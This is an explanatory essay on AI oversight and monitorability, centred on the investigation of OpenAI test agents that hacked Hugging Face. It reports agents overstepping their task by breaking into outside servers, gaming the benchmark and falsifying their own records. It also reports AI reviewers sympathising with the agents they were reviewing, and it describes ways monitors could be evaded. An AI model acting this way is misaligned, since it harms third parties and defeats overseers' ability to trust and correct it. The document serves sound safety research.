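# Whether oversight can keep pace with more capable AI agents, and what changes when their reasoning is no longer written down

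## Why AI agents may become harder to understand as they improve

An AI agent is an AI model that works through a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line, whereas a chatbot mostly replies to what a user types. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) describes an agent as a system that turns a user's broad goal into a plan and acts on that plan across websites, files and programs. Some agents work for days, and some work alongside hundreds of others.

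Oversight of an AI agent means finding out what it is doing or has done, and why, well enough for the people responsible for it to act on the answer. This includes monitoring the agent while it runs and investigating after something goes wrong. Researchers disagree about whether oversight will keep up as agents improve. Some argue that people can understand today's agents only because of several convenient conditions, which may not last. Others expect that better AI will also be better at overseeing agents.

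### The evidence an agent leaves

The language models inside these agents are neural networks that produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. To produce each token, the network runs once from input to output through a stack of layers, which is called a forward pass. Each layer computes long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next layer. The network outputs text only at the end of the pass, as a single token, which is then added to the input for the next pass.

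Most current models write working notes to themselves, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. The software around the agent stores these notes, the agent's actions and the results its tools return in a transcript of each run. A monitor, which is usually another AI model but can be a person, reads some of this evidence and flags problems. Monitorability is how well a monitor can use the available evidence to tell what a given agent is doing.

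The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a government body that studies and tests advanced AI. Its paper *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* lists four places where an overseer can look: activations, the chain of thought, actions on the outside world, and messages between agents. Each provides different information. If an agent deletes a log file, the action shows that the file is gone. The chain of thought may show whether the agent was freeing disk space or hiding a failed test, and messages may show that another agent asked for the deletion. The activations hold the computation that produced the decision, but as numbers that nobody can read directly.

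### The argument and its four conditions

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, concluded in August 2026 that incidents are getting harder to understand faster than better AI is helping people to understand them. He had just spent several days investigating how agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. He also listed four conditions that had made this investigation easier than later ones will probably be. This pessimistic argument has five premises, which are compared with those conditions below.

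1. More agents on longer runs produce more evidence than people can read. The condition that helps today is limited scale. The Hugging Face incident was very large, but Greenblatt expects future ones to involve, for example, teams of agents that run entire companies.
2. More capable work is harder to follow. Here it helped that the agents were not generally much more capable than people, though they may have exceeded them in a few narrow skills.
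3. Reasoning may leave readable text and take place entirely, or almost entirely, in activations. The agents in this case reasoned and communicated in natural language.
4. Agents may gain reasons to mislead whoever examines their work. A "reason" in this sense requires no inner malice. It is enough that training has rewarded outcomes that an honest record would put at risk.
5. The AI reviewers who fill the gap left by human readers may share those reasons. The investigators had no strong grounds to think that their AI reviewers would sabotage the inquiry.

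The last two premises both assume that the AI reviewers are not working against the investigators. Greenblatt's list has no separate entry for the honesty of the agents under investigation, even though those agents were tampering with records. The tampering was aimed at an automated scorer, and Greenblatt (2026) reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. That was lucky, and it arguably belongs among the conditions.

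Some of these premises are better supported than others. As agents are used more widely, the volume of evidence will almost certainly grow. Whether agents stop reasoning in readable text depends on design choices that developers have not yet made or could reverse. Investigators have not observed AI reviewers colluding, but they cannot rule it out.

### How much can people read?

Volume may become a problem well before difficulty does. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) makes this argument about AI-written research: reviewers could drown in output that they would be perfectly able to understand one piece at a time. A simple model shows how quickly this can happen. If N agents write L tokens each, and people can read R tokens in the time available, then

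share read = R / (N × L)

Doubling the number of agents halves the share, and doubling the length of their runs as well cuts it to a quarter of its original value.

In the Hugging Face inquiry, described in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reviewed about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. If the average were two million tokens, a figure used here only for illustration, the total would be 2.6 billion. A person reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day gets through roughly 160,000 tokens a day. The three investigators had six days on site, so reading full time they would have covered about 2.9 million tokens, or one in every 900.

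An investigator who reads only a small share of the transcripts can still estimate how common a behaviour is, provided the sample is random. The precision depends mainly on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the share. But a random sample may miss rare events. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators and a researcher at the evaluation organisation METR, described an example in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face*. An automated search of 1,200 transcripts found only about half a dozen agents that had even considered alerting a human. If there were six, someone reading 100 of those transcripts at random would have had about a 59 percent chance of missing them all.

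Coordination between agents is even harder to review by sampling, because reviewers usually need both agents' transcripts to understand an exchange. If they read a random tenth of the transcripts, they will see both sides of only about one exchange in a hundred.

R may shrink while N and L grow. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) warns that people who rely on AI have fewer chances to build the expertise they need to oversee it, and that real-time human oversight may be infeasible for systems of many interacting agents.

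Investigators respond by delegating the reading to AI. Wijk and his colleagues used AI agents to read and summarise other agents' transcripts, and these analysis agents produced well over a thousand pages. Reading and checking those pages is less work for people than reading the transcripts, but each analysis agent could take in only a tiny fraction of the data at once. Sloan (2026) argues in *Slop-vestigation and the digital pantograph* that people who have an AI read documents for them get answers to the questions they asked, but miss the new questions they would have thought of while reading. For an investigator who does not yet know what happened, those questions may be more useful than the answers.

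### Capability, ambition and risk

Part of the growth in N and L comes from agents' ambition and has little to do with their skill. Ambition here means how long their projects last, how many resources and other agents they draw in, and how far they go beyond the assigned task. Two equally skilled agents might respond very differently to an impossible assignment. One might try for an hour and report failure, and a supervisor could read the whole transcript that afternoon. The other might recruit a hundred agents, build shared tools and spend four days looking for a way around the rules. The two could score the same on a test of skill, yet the second would leave thousands of times as much evidence, spread over many records.

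Capability tests may give little warning that an agent will overstep its instructions or hide what it does. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) charts incidents by overreach (how far an agent knowingly went past the user's intended scope) and deceptiveness (what it did to avoid detection), both of which are distinct from capability. Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, likewise treats scale, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness as dimensions of propensity, meaning what agents tend to do. She compares the Hugging Face incident with typical publicly documented cheating from six months earlier, in which single agents edited test cases or opened answer files. The Hugging Face incident involved more than a thousand agents on research projects that outlasted any one agent's run. Six months is a short time for such a change, but the comparison sets an extreme incident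 against typical ones and cannot by itself establish a trend.

In Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?*, Greenblatt gives three reasons. First, models that are better at opaque reasoning, which leaves no readable trace, are more likely to become seriously misaligned, by which he means that they strategically deceive their developers and work against them without anyone detecting it or training it out. Second, more capable models get more work, wider permissions and less human checking. Third, they are more likely to succeed if they try to sabotage research, escape control or gain power.

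The first two routes directly affect oversight. Opaque reasoning removes some of the evidence overseers could check, and wider use increases the volume of the rest while removing people from the process.

Greenblatt also roughly estimates the risk if a developer makes no special effort against hidden misalignment. He judges it to be about as bad as a 0.25 percent chance of AI takeover when AIs speed up AI research and development threefold, 5 percent when they speed it up tenfold, and 25 percent when they are just capable enough to automate it fully. These numbers are guesses, as he says, and the hundredfold rise from first to last matters more than any single value. He expects substantially lower risk where chains of thought stay readable.

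### Why written reasoning is useful evidence

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, gave two reasons to expect a model's written reasoning to reveal what it is doing. Models need to write their reasoning down on hard tasks, and they tend to do so on easier tasks anyway.

Models need a written chain of thought for long problems because of the design of the Transformer, the type of network behind nearly all leading models. In a forward pass, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. A later pass can use activations from previous tokens, but only in layers above the ones that produced them. A network with 100 layers can therefore link at most about 100 layer-computations in a row, however many tokens it has already processed. To solve a problem that takes a thousand dependent steps, it has to put intermediate results into tokens, which re-enter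 at the first layer and pass through the whole network again. The chain of thought thus serves as working memory, much as paper does in long division.

This shows that some of the reasoning must pass through text, but not that people can read it. In principle, a model could give ordinary words private meanings. Korbak and his colleagues think current models mostly avoid this because they first learn from enormous amounts of human writing and then write their own reasoning in a similar way. The externalized reasoning property is their combined claim that a Transformer must use its chain of thought as working memory for sufficiently difficult tasks, and that people can understand this chain of thought by default.

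The tendency to think aloud comes instead from training. Developers train reasoning models largely by rewarding good final answers, without grading the notes directly, so the notes can contain things that training would penalise in an answer. Korbak and his colleagues cite models that wrote "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage" before doing so.

The two reasons support conclusions of very different strength. If a certain harm requires long reasoning, and long reasoning has to appear in text, then a clean chain of thought is real evidence that the agent was not planning that harm. If the model merely has a habit of thinking aloud, monitors can catch some misconduct they would otherwise miss, but a clean chain of thought is little evidence of good behavior, since the model could have planned the harm without writing it down. Even on a hard task, the harmless part of the reasoning might appear in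 text while the incriminating part stays in activations. The gravest harms may also not require difficult reasoning, particularly once people routinely trust agents with high-stakes work in which a single bad action is enough.

All of this depends on how developers build and train models. The more reasoning a model can complete without writing, the fewer tasks force it to write. A looped model, which runs the same layers several times before it produces a token, directly relaxes the depth limit. The *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, also describes the ability to monitor a model's written reasoning as fragile and warns that technical and commercial pressures could eliminate it. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra performs better and is better at avoiding monitoring.

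### What 25 experts expect

Oversight also relies on evidence other than readable reasoning, and that evidence is at risk too. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues examined it for UK AISI in *Loss of Oversight* (May 2026). They interviewed 25 experts from leading AI developers, government, non-profit organisations and universities, reviewed the literature and added their own analysis. For each source of evidence, they asked which properties of current AI make it useful, how those properties could disappear and what developers could do to keep them. They identified more than twenty ways oversight could degrade.

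The team rated each route for likelihood and severity. "Likely" means a 55 to 75 percent chance that the problem reaches the stated severity before AI fully automates AI research and development. The top severity rating means substantial damage to a source of evidence with no clear fallback. The ratings do not cover systems far beyond human ability.

| Source of evidence | Value today | Main weakness or threat |
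|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | The most informative signal for monitoring | Training and design changes may make it less readable or less complete |
| Actions alone | A floor, useful where harmful actions are plainly incriminating | Insufficient without knowledge of the reasoning |
| Tests before release | Can expose unwanted abilities and tendencies | Models increasingly recognise tests and behave differently in them |
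| Memory and messages | Mostly text that people can read | Future systems may store memories as numbers or keep learning between sessions |
| Activations | Simple classifiers already serve some commercial products | More advanced methods are too immature for broad safety-critical use |
| Training for honesty | An early-stage source of confessions and candid reports | Good behaviour in training may not carry over to real use |

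Taylor and his colleagues conclude that current oversight is likely to degrade unless developers intervene, and that newer methods are not yet mature enough to replace it. Part of their argument is that oversight could degrade in many ways, even though each one is uncertain. If there were twenty independent threats with a 10 percent chance each, there would be an 88 percent chance that at least one came true. The real threats are not independent, though, and losing one source of evidence need not make the others fail, so they recommend using several methods that fail for different reasons. They also urge developers to keep reasoning and memory in text, keep the most fragile evidence out of training, and preserve logs good enough to reproduce an incident.

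The likelihoods are informed judgements, and the experts disagreed on important points, including whether latent reasoning, which a model carries from step to step in activations instead of text, will replace written reasoning. They also disagreed on whether watching an agent's actions and blocking or reversing the suspicious ones could be enough for oversight.

UK AISI's own summary of the paper says that existing techniques largely work well on today's systems. Writing in a personal capacity, the paper's lead author, Jordan Taylor, called current oversight "pretty decent", though he suggested that overseers may be playing on "easy-mode". He said that people can usually catch AIs that deliberately do bad things, but made an exception for flaws the model itself is unaware of, such as a hidden backdoor.

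### The case that oversight will keep up

The reading-share formula looks bleak because it is based on human readers. AI reviewers use the same technology as the agents, so any advance that makes agents faster, cheaper or more capable is also available to reviewers. A developer that pays for one token of review per ten tokens of agent work keeps that ratio whether it runs a hundred agents or a million. The Hugging Face inquiry provides some support for this. Wijk and his colleagues wrote that a similar investigation in the same time would have been completely infeasible without AI help, and that better prompts somewhat improved the results.

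Reviewing work may also be easier than producing it. Filling in a hard sudoku can take an hour, but confirming that a finished grid is correct takes a minute. *The Oversight Game* (2025) recounts a more powerful version of this idea from computer science, in which two AIs defend opposing answers before a judge. If both play optimally, a judge that can do only a modest amount of computation can settle any question in a class known as PSPACE, which includes problems that may take an astronomical time to solve directly, such as who wins a complicated board game from a given position. The debaters do the searching, each attacking the weakest point in the other's case, so the judge needs to follow only the one line of play on which they end up disagreeing.

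An overseer does not have to understand everything agents do. One incriminating sentence in one transcript can be enough to stop a run, and a scheme with many participants offers many chances to find such a sentence. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel used to think a conspiracy among AIs was implausible for this reason, since a single informer would expose it. Commercial pressure may also keep agents understandable. Semafor suggested that nobody will want agents that decide by themselves to hack other companies, so groups of agents may reach the limit of their useful size before they become impossible to understand.

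These arguments are serious, and they are strongest for questions with a clear test, such as whether a program works. AI reviewers have a weaker record on questions without one, such as why several hundred agents joined an attack. Greenblatt's analysis agents had about the same general ability as the agents they studied, but evidently lacked matching skill at investigation. They often missed key details or were confidently wrong, and his team believed that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of those errors.

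Checking also gets harder as the gap in ability widens. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) modelled chains of oversight in which trusted models supervise stronger ones, which then become the trusted supervisors of even stronger models. The study measured ability on the Elo scale used in chess, where a 400-point lead means the stronger player should outscore the weaker by about ten to one. At that gap, oversight succeeded 51.7 percent of the time in debate, but only 13.5 percent in the deception game Mafia, 10.0 percent in a game about backdoors hidden in code and 9.4 percent in a war game. The spread suggests that success depends a good deal on how the task is set up, which leaves room for improvement.

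Patel withdrew his objection after the Hugging Face findings. None of the agents that considered alerting a human did so. A fixed budget for review also achieves very little if the reviewers side with the agents. Cotra said the investigation's method was "completely not robust" to a reviewer that withheld the most worrying material, though she did not believe this had happened.

### What keeping pace would mean

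Both sides are making claims about how fast the demand for oversight and the capacity to provide it grow. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) calls the difference between the two the "oversight gap". Oversight keeps pace if capacity grows at least as fast as demand. Demand grows with the number of agents, the length of their runs and the effort needed to understand each page they produce. Capacity grows with the number of skilled people and with how much verified understanding AI tools help them gain per hour of work.

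Suppose that over one year the number of agents doubles, their runs double in length, and each page of the record takes 25 percent more effort to understand. The work of overseeing them then grows fivefold. If the developer hires 25 percent more overseers, their tools must yield four times as much verified understanding per hour for oversight to keep pace, so even a threefold improvement would not be enough.

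The word "verified" matters here because an AI reviewer that reads a hundred times more but makes errors nobody catches adds less capacity than its reading speed suggests, and one that conceals the worst findings may add none for the most serious problems. Greenblatt's claim that difficulty is growing faster than help compares two such rates. His investigation measured neither, since it showed only how hard one incident was to understand at one time, with one generation of tools. Estimating a rate requires at least two comparable measurements, such as the hours, money and number of uncaught errors it takes to reach a reliable account of similar incidents in successive generations of agents.

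## Investigating the attack by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke out of their test environment and into Hugging Face's production systems. This was in many ways an easy case for oversight because the agents reasoned in readable text, OpenAI had stored most of what they wrote, and it let outside investigators see it. Still, OpenAI did not connect its agents with the attack until July 20, and the investigators had to use AI for most of the reading.

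### From one test task to a shared project

The test was ExploitGym, a benchmark that gives an agent a piece of software with a known flaw and asks it to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden string, called a flag. OpenAI said in its August 2026 technical report that it ran the test with some safeguards switched off to measure the most its models could do. Starting on July 7, it launched tens of thousands of agents, each in its own environment. Wijk and colleagues attribute about 95 percent of the agents in the attack to an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to the public.

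Many of the tasks had no solution. The benchmark's developers estimate that the specified flaw is useless in 30 to 40 percent of the target programs, and OpenAI counted 198 tasks out of 898 that no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. Agents were more than forty times as likely to discuss an unsolved task as one that a model had solved, which suggests that they mostly sought help when they had no way to solve the task.

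One such agent spent hours on its task before concluding that the flaw could not work. It had noticed other agents fetching software through the same internal repository, and it left a request for help where they would see it. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had sent over a thousand messages. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on this improvised message board.

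The agents took four hours to find a way to produce the correct flag for any task. They had read the research paper on ExploitGym and inferred that an automated scorer would check their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had not obtained its flag in the intended way. They therefore spent the following days trying to deceive this scorer. OpenAI ran no such check, and any agent could have submitted its flag and received full marks.

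This mistake turned many separate tasks into one shared project. An agent with a large budget took over the notes of the agent that had started the board and began assigning work to others, eventually hundreds. Some tried to swap the programs under attack for easier versions, while others tried to alter records or learn how the scorer worked. Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that traced back to this coordinator. Agents also volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own runs, because the results would help the rest. One hesitated to throw away its remaining budget, wrote that fairness was a reason to go ahead, and appears to have done so. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Cotra compared the agents to students who steal an answer key and then look for the surveillance footage so they can replace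 it.

The attack on Hugging Face grew out of the same project. Agents targeted the company's servers because they might hold datasets or records of earlier test runs that would show how the scorer worked. On July 10 an agent found working Hugging Face credentials that users had exposed on the public internet, and the next day agents got into the company's servers. About 700 agents took part, including over 90 percent of the 533 that were already established on the board. OpenAI reports that they ran code on 41 production machines and copied four private code repositories. In less than 13 hours, they went from running commands on one machine to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers. Early on July 12 most of the leading agents stopped at the same moment, and the investigators could not establish why. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on July 13.

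### Why the agents joined

Wijk and colleagues had AI reviewers label the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives. The reviewers found that 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 wanted to help other agents. The investigators had no time to check these labels carefully, so the broad ranking is more reliable than the exact counts.

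In the samples the investigators checked, agents often wrote that they were doing something nobody had asked for, and none concluded that hacking Hugging Face was part of the task, so ignorance of the rules does not explain the attack. One agent noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it." A few agents held back. One described the activity as malicious and refused to take part. Another proposed to the board that it email a researcher to ask for access to a dataset, but a second agent vetoed this as social engineering (manipulating a person to get access), and the first obeyed. The agent that cast the veto had also found the exposed credentials, so it evidently had some limits, though odd ones. An overseer would have learned little about whether these agents would commit a violation by testing only whether they could recognise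 one.

OpenAI traces the behaviour partly to training. Its staff reviewed chains of thought from earlier training runs and found agents that had been rewarded for copying hidden answers or breaking into parts of their environment. In one of the runs that produced the research model, the more serious kinds of unauthorised exchange between agents rose sharply during training. Agents allowed more reasoning were also more likely to end up on the message board. OpenAI describes the incident as an outlier that required a combination of impossible tasks, great persistence and messages from other agents. In its preliminary experiments, the instructions and software it uses for customers cut agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure on ExploitGym to less than one percent of the baseline.

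That last result is more reassuring about customers' agents than about research inside the company, where models often run without those protections. The retrospective review also shows that the warning signs had been present in readable text since the training runs. OpenAI found them by searching after the attack.

### The alarms before the attack

OpenAI's staff had several chances to notice what was going on. The dates below come from the company's technical report and the outside inquiry.

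| 2026 | What agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Exchanged notes through a shared repository during training and reached the internet | An internal OpenAI team observed an agent doing both |
| June 26–27 | Gained administrator access to the repository | Responders traced an alert to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advised that it need not stop |
| July 4–5 | Overloaded the repository until it failed | Responders found the break-in and rebuilt the repository |
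| July 7–8 | Started a new message board | OpenAI resumed the tests |
| July 11–13 | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face cut off their access |
| July 16 | Kept running | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered an attack |
| July 19–20 | Broke into more of OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI followed up an alert and recognised the connection |

The June alert is the most telling. Responders had worked out that an ExploitGym run was using the repository as an improvised message board and as a route to other systems. Yet OpenAI writes that on July 5 and 6, while it was repairing the damage, its incident response leaders did not understand that the board existed or why the agents' communication mattered. The company had the information but treated the break-in as a software fault, and after it fixed the fault, the agents found another way to communicate.

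Monitoring the agents' chains of thought might have made the problem harder to misjudge. OpenAI had used such monitoring mainly on internal coding work, and its current system was not running on these tests. OpenAI says this system would have caught the first relevant activity and paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

This is plausible, since agents announced in their reasoning that they had found the message board, in one case with "OH MY GOD!" But OpenAI revised the monitor after the incident, when it knew what to look for, and it does not report how often the revised monitor would raise false alarms on ordinary runs. Somebody must also act on the alarm, and in June nobody did. OpenAI now expects its staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. One employee of METR and one of Redwood Research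 later spent three weeks stress-testing the company's monitoring and still found new vulnerabilities.

### Six days with 1,300 transcripts

The outside inquiry tested whether people could reconstruct the events afterwards. OpenAI first invited Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt for two days at the end of July. They kept finding gaps in their information, so OpenAI invited them back for two days in early August and two more in mid-August.

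There was too much text for an ordinary investigation. At an illustrative average of two million tokens per transcript, a person who reads 330 tokens a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 65 years to read the whole set once. OpenAI initially let the investigators' AI tools process 40 million tokens a minute, enough to read the set once in 65 minutes, and later raised the limit to 400 million. The investigators used an estimated $400,000 of free AI credits from OpenAI, or roughly $300 per transcript.

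The investigators also received the data in stages. On the first visit they got about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, and then some 200 more. When they traced a sample of messages back to the agents that wrote them, they realised that these transcripts covered only a minority of the attack. OpenAI repeated this with a larger sample and estimated the share at roughly 30 percent. The investigators did not get a nearly complete set until the last visit. To check it, they drew 100 messages at random and had an AI agent search for the author of each. It found the exact action behind 93 messages and a likely author for six more, and failed on one. One failure in 100 is consistent with up to about 5 percent of messages having authors missing from the set.

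The investigators revised their account with each new batch. On their third visit, they learned that "PHASEONE", a word that appeared all over the message board, was an agent's name, usually that of the main coordinator. During the first two visits they had thought it meant a stage of a large project. They also discovered only on the third visit that agents had succeeded in falsifying parts of their own records. If the inquiry had ended after the two days originally planned, it would have missed one of its most important findings.

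The investigators could not run the research model behind most of the attack because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. The company said that its own researchers had no access either. A transcript shows only what an agent did once. To find out what it would have done with a solvable task, with a clearer warning, or without the other agents, someone has to run the model again and change one condition at a time. METR had asked for such experiments in July. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR also proposed searching the training data and warned that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

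### How AI agents did the reading

The investigators gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which often directed large trees of subagents. These analysis agents searched the transcripts in "sweeps", looking for one kind of behaviour in each, such as helping other agents, deceiving people or tampering with records.

Each sweep began by splitting every transcript into sections short enough for the model to process at once. For each section, the model listed any entries that showed the behaviour, explained what was happening and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Another agent then read the highest-rated entries and a random sample of the rest, consulted some of the transcripts for context, and wrote a report of its conclusions. The investigators read these reports and checked excerpts by hand where they could.

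They ran twelve sweeps over the full set. They didn't have time to read and use much of the results from at least three of the sweeps, which covered joint projects, team structures and the evasion of security checks.

Perrigo (2026), in *OpenAI's Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI*, reported that the investigators warned that relying on AI agents could weaken their findings, partly because the agents made mistakes. One agent overlooked a large amount of data while preparing an early chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another made up differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators expect that other mistakes remain in their report.

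Missed cases are harder to find than false hits. The search for agents that thought of alerting a human returned ten excerpts, of which between three and six were real. The investigators could rule out the false hits quickly by reading them, but cases the search missed don't appear in its results. The search for falsified records overlooked some cases the investigators already knew about, including one by the agent that had started the message board, so the method does miss cases. Their finding that almost no agent considered alerting anyone relies on a search whose miss rate nobody measured.

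The results also depended on the definitions used. A strict search found that at least 20 percent of agents showed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, whereas earlier searches with looser criteria gave about 50 percent.

### Reviewers that took the agents' side

A second concern was that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In the clearest example, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face code repository and labelled it as harmless diagnostics. The analysis agent's account did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive, and Wijk and colleagues call the account substantially misleading.

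The investigators then asked another analysis agent to review the case. It replied that the first account might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, because the attacking agent had approval from the message board and, for all it knew, from the repository's owner too. But the board consisted of other agents taking part in the same attack. The investigators saw no outright lie in either account and no evidence that either analysis agent had played down the deception on purpose.

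The second review made matters worse because it erred in the same direction as the first. Two reviewers who each miss one in five serious cases will together miss only one in 25 if their mistakes are unrelated, but still one in five if they miss the same cases. Two agents running on the same model are likely to miss mostly the same cases.

The investigators fear that sympathy with the agents caused the write-ups to understate deception and to overstate how impressive and well coordinated the agents were. This casts doubt on the inquiry's most reassuring conclusion, that agents rarely tried to deceive people, and on some of its most alarming ones. The better-supported findings are those the investigators could confirm by other means, such as the number of messages on the board and the break-in, which Hugging Face documented itself.

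It is unclear why the model took the agents' side. It may be lenient towards copies of itself and close relatives, or it may go along with whatever narrator it is reading. One model did nearly all of the reviewing, so the inquiry cannot distinguish between these explanations. One could test them by giving the same transcripts to models from several developers, and by changing only the label identifying which model wrote them. If reviewers were more lenient when the label named their own model or a close relative, using another company's model as the reviewer would help. If every model sided with whatever narrator it read, changing the reviewer would not help, and better instructions would be more promising.

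### If the reviewer had lied

About 5 percent of the agents in the attack were GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also the main research tool for the investigation. The investigators therefore had to consider that it might deliberately mislead them. They add that reading so many transcripts about cooperation between agents could have made the model more inclined to collude. They did not notice it lying, but they are not confident that they would have caught it.

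One reason to believe her is that current agents are not very good at sustained deception. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, assessed the risk of rogue deployments, meaning agents that keep running inside a company without its knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. The Decoder reports that METR documented 44 incidents in which agents knowingly acted against their users' intentions, including by faking results and trying to cover their tracks. According to *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, METR nonetheless concluded that agents lacked the strategic judgement and reliability to make a rogue deployment withstand a serious investigation.

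Poor judgement currently limits both the agents under investigation and the agents investigating them. Wijk and colleagues write that they saw this weakness in investigating agents during the Hugging Face inquiry and in earlier work of this kind. Better judgement would help both groups, and nobody knows which would gain more. A reviewer that seldom lost track of the evidence would be far more useful, but if it wanted to hide something, it would also be far better at choosing what to leave out.

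In her essay on what surprised her about the attack, Cotra wrote that within six months, frontier agents would probably be able to set up a covert and lasting rogue deployment. She also wrote that, compared with the cheating known from half a year earlier, the incident felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover. Events can prove the forecast wrong, but the comparison is an impression, and there is no agreed scale for checking it. She told Axios that focusing only on secure test environments is a "losing battle", because future agents with the same motives will be better at finding holes.

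### Records that the agents had falsified

In at least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7 percent, agents falsified small entries, so the record of a command or its result does not match what happened. Every case the investigators found was a minor experiment and easy to recognise. They believe the true share is somewhat higher because their sweep missed some cases.

More skilful falsification would be harder to find, so the absence of serious cases is weaker evidence than it looks. Wijk and colleagues answer that a wide gap separates these experiments from tampering that leaves no trace, and that they would have expected to see moderately skilful attempts before agents reached that level. The argument is reasonable for the days they studied, but weaker for the following week, when agents got deeper into OpenAI's systems. OpenAI collected the copy of the message board only on July 20, after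 agents had gained access that would have let them edit it.

OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see, but Wijk and colleagues found altered results in the transcripts that OpenAI gave them. Both could be true if the graders and monitors use a different log from those transcripts. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before it came out and did not try to confirm its contents.

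The falsification came to light largely through the agents' own reasoning, which was often candid even where the record of their actions was false. They wrote openly about what they were forging and for whom, and a search for agents planning to manipulate their chains of thought found none. They seem to have expected a scorer to read their actions but not their reasoning, and one wrote, "Our thoughts aren't necessarily logged?" This is good evidence for the value of written reasoning, although the agents' candor depended on a mistaken assumption that later models may not share. METR has since argued that, as AI systems begin to cover up evidence, developers should treat the tools for observing them as security-critical infrastructure.

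### Who set the limits of the inquiry

OpenAI chose the period under investigation and agreed with the investigators on seven questions, covering the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment, collaboration, and ExploitGym's role. The investigation's scope excluded whether the behaviour belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, how training had produced their motives, and OpenAI's safeguards and handling of the incident. Axios noted that the inquiry dealt mostly with July 7 to 13, although OpenAI had seen signs of trouble as early as May.

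OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. The investigators' private version had more than a hundred verbatim excerpts from the agents' chains of thought, but OpenAI allowed them to publish only thirty. They had to paraphrase others. Some critics concluded that nobody should call such an inquiry independent, since OpenAI controlled what the investigators could see and publish and will decide whether to invite them again.

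The investigators replied to much of this in the report itself. They state that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment apart from the free credits, and they say OpenAI shared more data whenever they showed that something was missing. They also acknowledge that concern about future access influenced judgement calls during drafting and redaction, because a harsh report might discourage companies from letting outsiders in, but they stand by their substantive claims.

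Given the investigators' statement, readers can be fairly confident that OpenAI did not redact a major finding about the agents' behaviour between July 7 and 13. But the investigation's scope excluded the most useful questions for preventing another incident, such as why staff let the June run continue. OpenAI answers some of them in its own report and says it is still reviewing others. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, Zvi Mowshowitz was disappointed by how little OpenAI reflected on its decisions and safety culture, and found the outside report far more revealing.

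### When no single transcript shows the plan

Most monitoring judges one agent at a time. This would probably have worked in July, because so many agents wrote about the message board, the cheating and the attack in plain terms. A more discreet group could divide the work so that each agent did something unremarkable. One might look up a document, another test a password and a third save a file. Even an honest and competent reviewer who read each transcript separately might pass them all.

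The incident partly supports this objection. The first message on the board was a string of abbreviations that looks nearly meaningless out of context, yet other agents often understood messages like it at once. Wijk and colleagues suggest that copies of the same model working on similar tasks share enough background to need few words. The investigators struggled to interpret messages until they could link each one to the agents that wrote and read it, which required nearly all the transcripts. If their early set had been transcripts from a random 30 percent of the agents, it would have included both sides of only about 9 percent of the exchanges.

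But agents that cooperate need some way to pass things on, and overseers can watch that too. Heavy traffic brought down the shared repository on July 4, and the alerts of June 27 and July 19 both came from security tools that watched networks and accounts without reading any agent's reasoning. A monitor could also group all runs that touch the same unusual files and review them as one case. That would have been a good way to find the main board, which by OpenAI's estimate carried at least 95 percent of the unsanctioned messages that passed through the repository. It would work less well for files that agents left on outside services.

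It may also be hard to say when one group of agents ends and another begins. On July 19, agents from a different OpenAI model, in a separate test, came across decryption material and code that earlier agents had left in the repository, and used them to regain administrator access. They did this without needing to exchange messages with the earlier agents, most of which had stopped running a week before.

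## The UK AI Security Institute's tests of frontier models

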